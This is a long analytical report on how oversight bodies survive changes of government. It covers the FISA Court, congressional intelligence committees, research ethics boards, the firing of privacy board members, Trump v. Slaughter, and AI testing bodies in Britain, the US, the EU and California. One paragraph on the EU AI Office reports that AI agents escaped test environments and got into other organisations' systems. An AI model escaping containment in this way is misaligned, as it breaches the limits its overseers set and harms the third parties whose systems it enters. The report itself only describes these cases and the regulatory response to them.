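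The reason for the pattern is also open to dispute. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that the same curve would appear if an agency's founding coalition slowly broke up while the agency found new supporters. The British finding that missed targets do not lead to closure is some evidence against the learning model, although a missed target is a much smaller event than the scandals the model is meant to explain.

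More surprisingly, agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. In the model's estimates, an agency's chance of lasting fifty years was over 15 percentage points higher if it always faced large deficits than if it always faced a surplus or small deficit. Carpenter and Lewis point to the cost of closing an agency, which involves paying severance, moving the work elsewhere and winning over the agency's supporters. However, closures were more common when unemployment was high, which they had not expected.

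### How laws change after they pass

An oversight body can keep its name and staff while Congress rewrites the law behind it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied amendments to significant federal laws. They found that Congress was more likely to amend a law if control of the government was divided between the parties when the law passed, or if the House and Senate were far apart ideologically at the time. According to a summary of their later work in the grants database Grantome, simpler and less divisive laws also last longer without major amendment.

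One-party control thus helps a coalition write a coherent founding law with fewer concessions to opponents, but it later removes obstacles to abolishing what others built. The finding also complicates the common advice to seek support from both parties. Broad support still appears to help, since less divisive laws last longer, but a law that two hostile parties negotiated clause by clause is likely to need revision. An institution may be safest if a single party controls the government when it is founded and much of the other party votes for the bill anyway.

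The 1978 surveillance law passed the Senate in much the same way, yet Congress has amended it many times, perhaps because it is complex and its subject kept changing. The 1974 law that created the Congressional Budget Office passed under divided government, and the office has survived. Two cases can't refute an average, but they suggest caution in using it to predict what will happen to a single body. Amendments are also hard to interpret, because Congress may amend a law to strengthen it.

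Outright repeal is more closely tied to the parties' political strength. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) collected major repeals over more than 130 years. They found that repeals surged when the majority party was united and when it had just returned to power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did after the 1994 elections.

### How far the numbers apply to oversight bodies

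These data include hardly any of the oversight bodies of the 1970s. Lewis excluded advisory commissions, as well as offices that every department has, such as inspectors general. The definition of an agency that he quotes also leaves out Congress and the courts, which excludes the intelligence committees and the FISA Court.

The averages can still serve as a rough benchmark. Leaving out the temporary National Commission, five of the wave's six main bodies are still active, whereas a constant termination rate of 2 per cent a year would leave about two. A Democratic Congress and President created several of the five in 1977 and 1978, and these have since outlasted at least three periods of full Republican control. The wave's bodies have survived better than ordinary agencies, though this may partly be because a list of a period's main reforms favours those that people still remember.

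It is also hard to decide when an agency has ended. Lewis treats the Office of Technology Assessment as having ended in 1995, although its founding statute is still in force. A board with a budget and a few staff but no quorum would count as surviving. The American agency data end in 1997, so they do not cover the closures of 2025 and 2026, some of which would be hard to classify. In July 2025, for example, the State Department took over what remained of the US Agency for International Development's programmes, although Congress had not passed a law abolishing the agency. If presidents can regularly do this, a statute will protect an agency less than it did in Lewis's period.

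Another difficulty is that legislators take the trouble to pass a statute with fixed terms and detailed duties for the agencies they care about most, and those agencies might have lasted under a weaker design. Lewis's models control for some differences, such as whether an agency has its own line in the budget, but they can't control for how much Congress wanted the agency.

A cleaner method is to compare proposals that only just passed with those that only just failed, since chance largely decides the outcome. *How long do policy changes matter* makes this comparison for state referendums since 1900 that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Many of the proposals that narrowly failed became law within a few years or decades, but after that the number stopped rising. This suggests that a narrow defeat can delay a policy for a very long time. Close votes in Congress are less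 suitable for this method, because party leaders usually know the count in advance and change the bill until it passes.

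## How well the surviving bodies have worked, and how they fared in 2025 and 2026

Counting the bodies that survived doesn't distinguish an overseer that approves everything from one that catches abuses. The FISA Court, the intelligence committees and the institutional review boards (IRBs) have existed long enough to have a record of how they use their powers. In 2025 and 2026, several oversight bodies lost members, and one of the main surveillance powers they oversee expired.

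### The FISA Court's approval rate

From 1979 to 2012, the FISA Court refused 11 of more than 33,900 government applications, or about one in 3,000. Critics call the court a rubber stamp because it refused so few.

| Year | Applications | Changed by the court | Refused in whole or part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1,727 | 79 | 4 |
| 2007 | 2,371 | 86 | 4 |
| 2012 | 1,789 | 40 | 0 |
| 2016 | 1,752 | 339 | 35 |
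| 2017 | 1,614 | 391 | 76 |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 261 | 72 |

The jump between 2012 and 2016 comes largely from a change in counting. The Justice Department's older figures covered final applications. Since a 2015 reform, the courts' administrative office has published figures too, which cover more kinds of request and include applications that the government altered or withdrew after the court objected to a draft.

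Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, described the drafting stage in letters to senators in 2013. Government lawyers usually send the court a draft about a week early. The court's staff lawyers question them about weak points, and the judge may signal that the application will fail as it stands. The government then adds facts, narrows the request or drops it. Over three months in 2013, Walton counted substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of cases, close to the share changed or refused in later annual figures. He also pointed out that judges approve ordinary criminal wiretaps even more readily, having refused five of about 13,600 between 2008 and 2012.

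The accuracy of the approved applications is a better test than the approval rate, and the Justice Department's inspector general checked this in 2019. The court had approved four successive applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them, including omitted facts that would have weakened the FBI's case. A follow-up review sampled 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting file for four of them, and the other 25 all appeared to contain errors, though the department later judged only a few of the errors material.

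These audits suggest that the court's review catches problems in what an application says, such as a weak argument, but misses what it leaves out. The court's lawyers cannot see documents the FBI has withheld, and the target has no lawyer there to ask for them.

### From single warrants to whole programmes

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. For years the presiding judge was the only member of the court who knew. The *New York Times* exposed the programme in December 2005, and another judge, James Robertson, resigned from the court within days. In January 2007 the administration persuaded one judge to authorise the surveillance, but a second judge read the law more strictly, and the administration turned to Congress. In 2008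 Congress passed a law that gave immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped. The law also contained Section 702, which, according to Nextgov, codified parts of the secret programme.

Section 702 changed what the court reviews. Under the 1978 procedure, each wiretap on a person in the United States needed its own application and evidence. Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the director of national intelligence submit yearly certifications that describe the kinds of foreign intelligence they want, along with rules for choosing targets, limiting what the agencies keep about Americans and searching the results. A judge checks the rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment but never sees the individual targets. One order covered about 89,000 targets in 2013, and the number had reached almost 269,000 by 2023.

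The court had already done something similar with telephone records, without a new statute. From 2006 it approved, every ninety days, the NSA's collection of records of who called whom for a large share of calls in the United States. The government relied on a law about business records. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked one of these orders in June 2013. The court did not issue an opinion explaining why the programme was legal until that August, seven years after first approving it. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the business records law had never authorised the collection. Congress ended the collection that year and told the FISA Court to appoint outside lawyers to argue in cases that raise new legal questions.

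The court's defenders can point to opinions declassified after the leak, in which judges were more critical of the NSA than the approval rate would suggest. In 2009 Walton found that the NSA had broken the rules on telephone records so often that a critical safeguard had "never functioned effectively", and for several months he made the agency ask permission before each search. In 2011 Judge John Bates found that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year under Section 702. He held part of the procedures unconstitutional, and the NSA changed them. But in both cases the court learned of the problem from the government, years after it began. Walton told the *Washington Post* in 2013 that the court could not investigate violations itself.

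The FBI's searches of Section 702 data are the best evidence that oversight has changed behaviour. The FBI has admitted improperly searching for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020. The court criticised such searches in several opinions, and Congress tightened the rules in 2024. According to Nextgov, FBI searches for Americans' information fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The fall of about 90 per cent in one year is hard to explain without outside pressure, though it does not prove that each remaining search was proper.

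### What the intelligence committees know

*Eyes on Spies* (2011), by the Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart, makes the most systematic case against the intelligence committees. It compares them with the committees on banking and the armed services. Far fewer legislators stayed on the intelligence committees long enough to master the subject, even though almost nobody can learn it anywhere else. House rules still move most members off after eight years. The committees also lack full control of intelligence spending, because an agency that loses an argument with them can try again with the appropriations committees.

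Zegart blames Congress more than the agencies for this. Members of the intelligence committee do secret work that wins few votes and interests few organised groups. Unlike members of the Armed Services Committee, they can't easily win contracts for their districts. The chairmen of other committees also don't want to give up jurisdiction. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission called intelligence oversight "dysfunctional". It proposed either one joint committee or a committee in each chamber that could both authorise and appropriate money, but Congress adopted neither.

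The Senate committee's inquiry into CIA interrogation shows that a determined committee can investigate an agency's abuses, but may do so years after they begin. The CIA began using brutal methods on terrorism suspects in 2002. It briefed a few senior members of the committees, who could not discuss what they heard with colleagues or most staff. The full committees learned of the programme in September 2006, on the day President Bush announced it to the public. A newspaper report that the CIA had destroyed recordings of interrogations prompted a first review, and in March 2009 the Senate committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation.

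The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff read more than six million pages of CIA records. Republicans withdrew from the work in 2009 after the Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry, which also made it hard to interview CIA officers. In December 2012 the committee approved a report of over 6,000 pages by 9 votes to 6. It concluded that the CIA's interrogation methods had not been an effective way to obtain intelligence and that the agency had misled the White House and Congress about them. The CIA disputed much of this. CIA employees also searched computers that the committee's staff were using, and the agency's director apologised for the search in 2014.

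The redacted summary came out that December, almost six years after President Obama had banned the methods. The committee had failed as a check on the programme while it was running, but its inquiry did help to change the law. In 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 to limit interrogators to techniques in the army's published manual. The limit became law that year, so a later president can't lift it with an executive order.

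Michael Glennon, a former counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thinks such failures are built in. In *National Security and Double Government* (2015), he argues that several hundred managers of the military and intelligence agencies make most security policy, while Congress, the courts and even presidents mainly lend it legitimacy. The overseers depend on these managers for information and fear being blamed if they overrule them and an attack follows. This would explain why Obama kept so much of Bush's surveillance. On this view, a weak overseer can be worse than none, because the public assumes somebody is checking.

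Nicaragua is a good counterexample for the committees' defenders. In 1984 Edward Boland, the House committee's chairman, led Congress in forbidding the intelligence agencies to spend money on the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Officials in the Reagan White House evaded the ban with private donations and profits from arms sales to Iran, which they would not have needed to do if the committee had been a façade. Defenders also argue that officials drop bad ideas because they expect to have to explain them to the committees. That is plausible, but no public record shows how many plans were dropped for this reason.

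The events of 2026 do not fit well with Glennon's theory that the president is a figurehead for the security managers. President Trump put Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and loyalist, in temporary charge of the intelligence agencies. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) recounts that Trump also ordered Jay Clayton, the nominee for the permanent post, to skip a confirmation hearing in June. Clayton did appear before the Senate committee in July, because the permanent job required the Senate's consent.

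### Review boards without a measure of harm

IRBs are easier to test than a secret court because researchers can send the same protocol to several boards. Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz did this in 1982 with three deliberately flawed protocols. The 22 university boards that took part applied ethical and scientific standards inconsistently, and some approved designs they should have rejected.

Ordinary research has produced similar results. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues described an attempt to run one low-risk observational study at 43 hospitals and clinics for military veterans. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 demanded a full one, and one rejected it as too dangerous. The paperwork took about 4,680 hours of staff time. In 2009 Congress's audit office invented a company and proposed a study of a fake surgical gel that doctors would pour into patients'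 abdomens. Two commercial boards rejected the study, but a third approved it.

Some disagreement is reasonable, since a local board may know that its hospital lacks the staff to run a study safely. But that seems unlikely to explain why decisions on an observational study ranged from exemption to rejection. Since 2020, federal rules have required most publicly funded studies at several American sites to use a single board. This saves time and hides disagreement between boards, but it does not show that the single board decides well.

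Nobody has measured how much harm IRBs prevent. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of IRBs and found plenty about their membership, costs and inconsistency, but little about whether they protect people. A proper test would compare research with and without review, but almost no institution could run one because the law requires IRBs.

In *The Censor's Hand* (2015), the law professor Carl Schneider concludes from this record that the system probably does more harm than good. Board members have reason to be too cautious, because approving a dangerous study may cause a scandal, while nobody can name the patients harmed when a board delays a useful treatment. Critics of research regulation often cite a project in which Michigan hospitals used a short checklist to prevent infections from catheters, and infections fell by up to two-thirds. In late 2007 federal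 officials ruled that the project had needed fuller ethics review, and the ruling delayed its expansion for several months.

Schneider is right that the burden of proof should fall on a system so expensive, but evidence is lacking on both its harms and its benefits. Researchers have measured the delays well but have hardly measured the deaths those delays cause. The boards' defenders also point to how research has changed. Before 1974, government doctors ran the Tuskegee study for forty years, and some defended it even after its exposure. Such a study is now nearly unthinkable in federally funded American research. Changes in medical ethics and the fear of lawsuits also contributed, so the boards deserve only part of the credit. The case for them is strongest for risky experiments on patients, while Schneider has the better argument on surveys and checklists.

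### The lapse of Section 702

In April 2026 the House passed a three-year renewal of Section 702, but the bill stalled in the Senate, and short extensions kept the law in force into June. On 11 June the House voted on another extension. All but seven Democrats opposed it, along with 19 Republicans, and the law expired the next day.

Some Republicans opposed renewing the power because they wanted the government to get a warrant before searching the data for information about Americans. Democrats refused to renew it while Pulte led the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Five days after the lapse, Trump said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed an election bill requiring voter identification.

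Surveillance continued after the law expired. The FISA Court had approved the year's certifications in March, and the 2008 law keeps existing orders in force until they run out. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Before the vote, the Speaker of the House had warned that about 65 per cent of the President's daily intelligence briefing depended on this surveillance power. A month later, Roll Call found little urgency in either chamber, and one Republican described the programme as "sort of dark, it's not really dark". Some members expect a court challenge to collection under an expired law.

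The lapse weakened the sunset clause as a tool for reformers. They had expected the deadline to force a choice between a warrant requirement and losing the programme, but the court's yearly approval meant that Congress could do nothing without immediately losing it. The real deadline is now in March. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026), which calls for tougher questioning of the intelligence agencies, notes that Democrats will control Congress by then, having won both chambers in the November elections.

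The prospect of a new majority has divided Democrats. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House committee, wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met because "it's going to be a very different 702" afterwards. Republican senator Mike Rounds suggested attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) attacks the plan and calls Himes the intelligence agencies' strongest ally in Congress. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant requirement for years, told Sledge in November that real reform had never felt so close.

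Himes's position is awkward for the view that overseers protect the public from the agencies. A committee that was partly meant to restrain surveillance now includes some of its most effective advocates. Legislators who specialise in intelligence learn what a programme produces from the people who run it, and often come to value the programme. Himes may still be right about Section 702, which has helped to stop terrorist attacks and trace hackers.

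### A watchdog that depends on its members

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cannot give agencies orders, but at its best it has had influence by reading secret files and publishing its conclusions. In January 2014, after the Snowden leak, it reported that it could find no case in which the bulk collection of telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Three of its five members also judged the programme illegal, and Congress ended it the following year. The board judged other surveillance more favourably, finding the core of Section 702 lawful and valuable in July 2014.

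For much of its existence, the board has been unable to do such work. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007, but it had no full-time chairman until 2013, and it lost its quorum again in 2017. The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reported that the eight or so staff had prepared for this, and that partisan disputes had also held up appointments under Bush and Obama. Presidents could already disable the board by leaving seats empty, well before one disabled it by dismissing members.

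The dismissals began on 21 January 2025, when the board's Democratic members received emails asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, were fired and sued. Judge Reggie Walton, a former presiding judge of the FISA Court, ruled in their favour in May. He reasoned that letting the president dismiss members without limit would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

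On appeal, the Justice Department argued that Congress had not granted removal protection when it rewrote the board's statute in 2007, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). The D.C. Circuit had already suspended Walton's order. In October 2025 it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a larger case about dismissals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). Even if LeBlanc and Felten win, a delay of almost two years will have used up a large part of a six-year term.

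### The end of removal protection

The larger case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces laws on competition and consumer protection. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and a 1914 statute allowed the President to remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court had upheld the same protection for FTC commissioners.

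On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six Supreme Court justices overruled the 1935 decision and held the protection unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to one President, so anyone who exercises part of that power acts for the President. In his view, the President must therefore be able to dismiss them, and voters can then hold the President responsible for the result. He found that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues in federal court.

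Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also predicted "chaos" in the lower courts because the majority had not said how far its rule extends. Her prediction is somewhat plausible, since the Court left several matters open.

- **The Federal Reserve.** On the same day the Court upheld removal protection for the central bank's governors, citing its distinct history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow.
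- **Specialised courts.** The majority did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court, who lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges.
- **Lower-ranking officials.** The ruling concerns the heads of agencies. A dispute over the dismissal of two immigration judges was the next test, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026).
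- **Bodies that only investigate.** The opinion repeats an older distinction between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress.

The distinction between investigating and enforcing could matter a lot to the privacy board, which writes reports and takes no action against private parties. If Congress explicitly protected its members from removal, a court might uphold that protection even after *Slaughter*. The distinction would not help LeBlanc and Felten if the judges agree with the government that the current statute does not protect members.

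The ruling quickly affected other bodies. The next day the Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal of a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints and was created by the 1978 reforms (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). By 10 July the last three members of the Election Assistance Commission, a bipartisan body that helps states run elections, had resigned or been dismissed (Gardenswartz, 2026, *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*). In November the D.C. Circuit was considering how the ruling affected dismissals at two other small boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

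When the Court strikes down removal protection, it normally leaves the rest of the statute in place, so the agency survives and keeps its powers, but the President gains control over how its leaders use them. The ruling therefore affects only the third sense of durability.

### Congress, courts or the executive

For most of the twentieth century, Congress could give one body both the power to enforce rules and some independence from the President. After *Slaughter*, it generally has to choose between the two, and the choice depends on where in the government the overseer is located.

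| Place | Who can remove its leaders | What it can do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of Congress | The chamber and its party leaders | Investigate, publish, block money or nominees | Information from the executive and a majority willing to ask |
| Court of life-tenured judges | Congress, by impeachment | Approve or refuse a request | A law requiring the government to apply, and honest applications |
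| Commission in the executive branch | The President, if it exercises executive power | Make rules, investigate, sue and penalise | The President's tolerance |
| Local board required by a funding rule | The institution that appoints it | Approve or refuse a project | The institution's good faith and federal money |

The President cannot dismiss a member of an intelligence committee, but a committee cannot fine a company or license a product, because the Constitution leaves the execution of laws to the executive. Congress's audit office, the GAO, faces the same limit. Because only Congress can start the removal of the GAO's head, the Supreme Court held in 1986 that this official could not carry out the law. A committee's independence also depends on which party controls it. One led by the President's party may decline to investigate, and voters can change that only every two years.

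The judges of the FISA Court have life tenure, so *Slaughter* does not affect them, and they are the most independent of the four. But they can rule only on what the government brings them, and in 2001 the government stopped bringing them some of its surveillance. A court also needs requests small enough to judge, and a request covering a whole year's programme is too large.

An executive commission remains the only one of these bodies that can write rules for an industry and punish violations. The Congressional Research Service lists ways for Congress to limit presidential control of commissions without protecting commissioners from removal. Congress could require a quorum before a commission acts, or a supermajority that includes at least one minority-party vote. The Senate could refuse to confirm nominees. Congress could also take powers back, though Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a concurring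 opinion that this would probably need enough votes to override a veto. An article in Just Security urges Congress to find other ways of supervising how agencies apply its laws.

A quorum rule suits regulators of companies much better than bodies that oversee the President's own agencies. It stops a President from dismissing a regulator's opposition members and then acting through one loyal member, but it also gives the President an easy way to halt an oversight body's work, as happened with the privacy board. Congress could let the remaining members of an oversight body continue to investigate and publish when seats are empty, though critics would then dismiss their reports as one side's opinion, as they did with the privacy board's report of April 2026.

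Dividing the work may be safer. Congress can keep investigation in its own committees and the GAO, and require a judge's approval for intrusive acts that are small enough for a judge to review individually. Rule-making and enforcement would stay with an executive agency whose leaders the President controls. A President could then weaken enforcement by replacing those leaders, but could not also dismiss the people whose job is to report that it had been weakened.

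## AI oversight bodies created since 2023 and how they have survived changes of government

Since 2023, governments have mostly put AI oversight inside the executive, where a successor can change it without asking the legislature. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models in November 2023, and both institutes have been through one change of governing party. The European Commission founded an office two months after those announcements, and California and New York passed laws in 2025.

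| Body or measure | Founded | Legal basis | Powers | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Decision by ministers | Tests models that companies agree to share | Roughly $80–90 million a year |
| US testing centre, now CAISSI | November 2023 | Decision by the Commerce Department | Tests models that companies agree to share | $10 million a year from Congress, plus a loan; under a third of the UK institute's staff |
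| European AI Office | January 2024 | Commission decision, then the AI Act | Demands information and evaluates models; the Commission can fine companies | More than 125 staff in 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | State statute | Requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents | No new agency |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | State statute | Similar to California's | New office in the state's financial regulator |
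| White House Accord | September 2026 | Voluntary agreement | None | Companies pay their own auditors |

### Britain's institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up earlier that year with £100 million. The institute is part of the science and technology department and has no statute of its own, so it cannot demand access to a model.

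Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not to work on bias or free speech. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but in July 2026 the institute still had no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

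The institute's funding has held up. Transformer reports that the institute has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, which had about $15 million, and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American centre's funding at $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget. The two ratios are fairly consistent because the $15 million includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

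The institute also seems to have influence without legal powers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. When OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in 2026, the accompanying documents listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, but none from the American centre. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because the companies decide what goes into these documents and the American centre may have reported problems privately.

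The change of party was a fairly weak test of whether a body founded by the Conservatives could survive under Labour, because Labour wanted more AI regulation than the Conservatives did and so had little reason to close it.

### The American institute and its three names

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 called for standardised evaluations of AI systems before their release. Two days later, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute survived because the department had created it by its own decision, which also meant that the next Commerce Secretary could remake it without Congress.

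In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security. Under the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre kept much of the institute's technical work, including voluntary testing agreements and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. CIO Dive reported that trade groups welcomed the change, although proposed budget cuts and departures at NIST had raised doubts about the centre's capacity.

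Under the rules David Lewis used to count agency deaths, the centre survived. Its name and some of its functions changed, but it stayed where it was and continued testing.

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (July 2026). NIST's director has since run the centre as well.

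Between those two departures, the centre briefly seemed to be growing. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of the agreements from its website without explanation.

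On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which moved much of the important work elsewhere. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. It also called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). The framework was voluntary and the government did not publish it. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked the government to release it, arguing that the process for reviewing models had to be public (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

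According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a week after the order that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while they implemented the order. Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the NSA's role but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and publish where possible. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) argued that outside researchers learn from open findings and that the centre's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

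The centre still published some findings. In July it and its British counterpart released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But in August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. About a year earlier, in July 2025, the same president's AI plan had told the centre to study this and publish the results where appropriate.

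Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards also helps attackers. But that doesn't justify the centre ending its reporting on propaganda, or the government taking down the terms of its testing agreements.

The centre also played only a small part in the year's largest decisions about AI models. In June its parent, the Commerce Department, ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off worldwide within hours and restored them gradually after negotiations. Around the same time, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but that the tests had little influence on a decision that presidential advisers and business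 leaders were fighting over. Five Democratic senators called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked what legal authority it rested on, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). The executive could therefore take a model off the market without relying on the judgement of its own testers.

### The move towards the White House

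After Trump told agencies on 29 September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

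The Associated Press story of 8 November describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed AI companies. Others thought the centre might gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

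The centre could gain influence and lose independence. In the summer, nobody with power had to listen to it, whereas officials who work near the president's advisers may get a hearing. But a tester that reports to the White House is less free to contradict it in public, and an informal arrangement leaves Congress with no document to examine when it wants to know who changed a report.

In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in statute, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would authorise $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, and order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Transformer argues that a statute would help to insulate the centre from politics and attract staff. A statute would certainly make the centre harder to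 close, but the history of the privacy board suggests that it would do much less to stop a president from removing the director or leaving the post empty, unless it also included a duty to publish that bound acting directors too.

### The European AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office by a decision of January 2024, within its digital policy department. The AI Act, which became law that summer, gave the Commission powers over companies that supply general-purpose AI models, and the office does most of the work of supervising them. Only the EU's Parliament and member governments can change the legislation that contains these powers, but ordinary Commission officials use them under political leadership.

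Since August 2025, the companies have had to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce serious dangers, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the American or British bodies has comparable powers.

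The Commission's first inquiries under the Act concern AI agents escaping from test environments, a problem the Act's drafters had barely considered. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents had done this and got into other organisations' systems. Euronews reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers these tests. If so, the Commission's first serious use of its powers could end in a dispute over whether they apply.

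European politicians have also begun to change the Act. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies had lobbied for a delay, and the technical standards they were supposed to follow were late. The powers over general-purpose models started on time. Ursula von der Leyen has led the Commission since before the office existed, so these changes don't yet show what a hostile successor would do.

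### How a working group led to a law in California

California's law followed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. That bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and hire auditors. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. When he vetoed the bill, he also announced that he would consult experts on a better approach.

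Three people led the working group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued a final report in June. The report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess models, that the law protect employees who report dangers and that the state collect incident reports. It cited tobacco companies, which knew about the harm from smoking long before the public did, as a case where earlier disclosure would have allowed earlier action.

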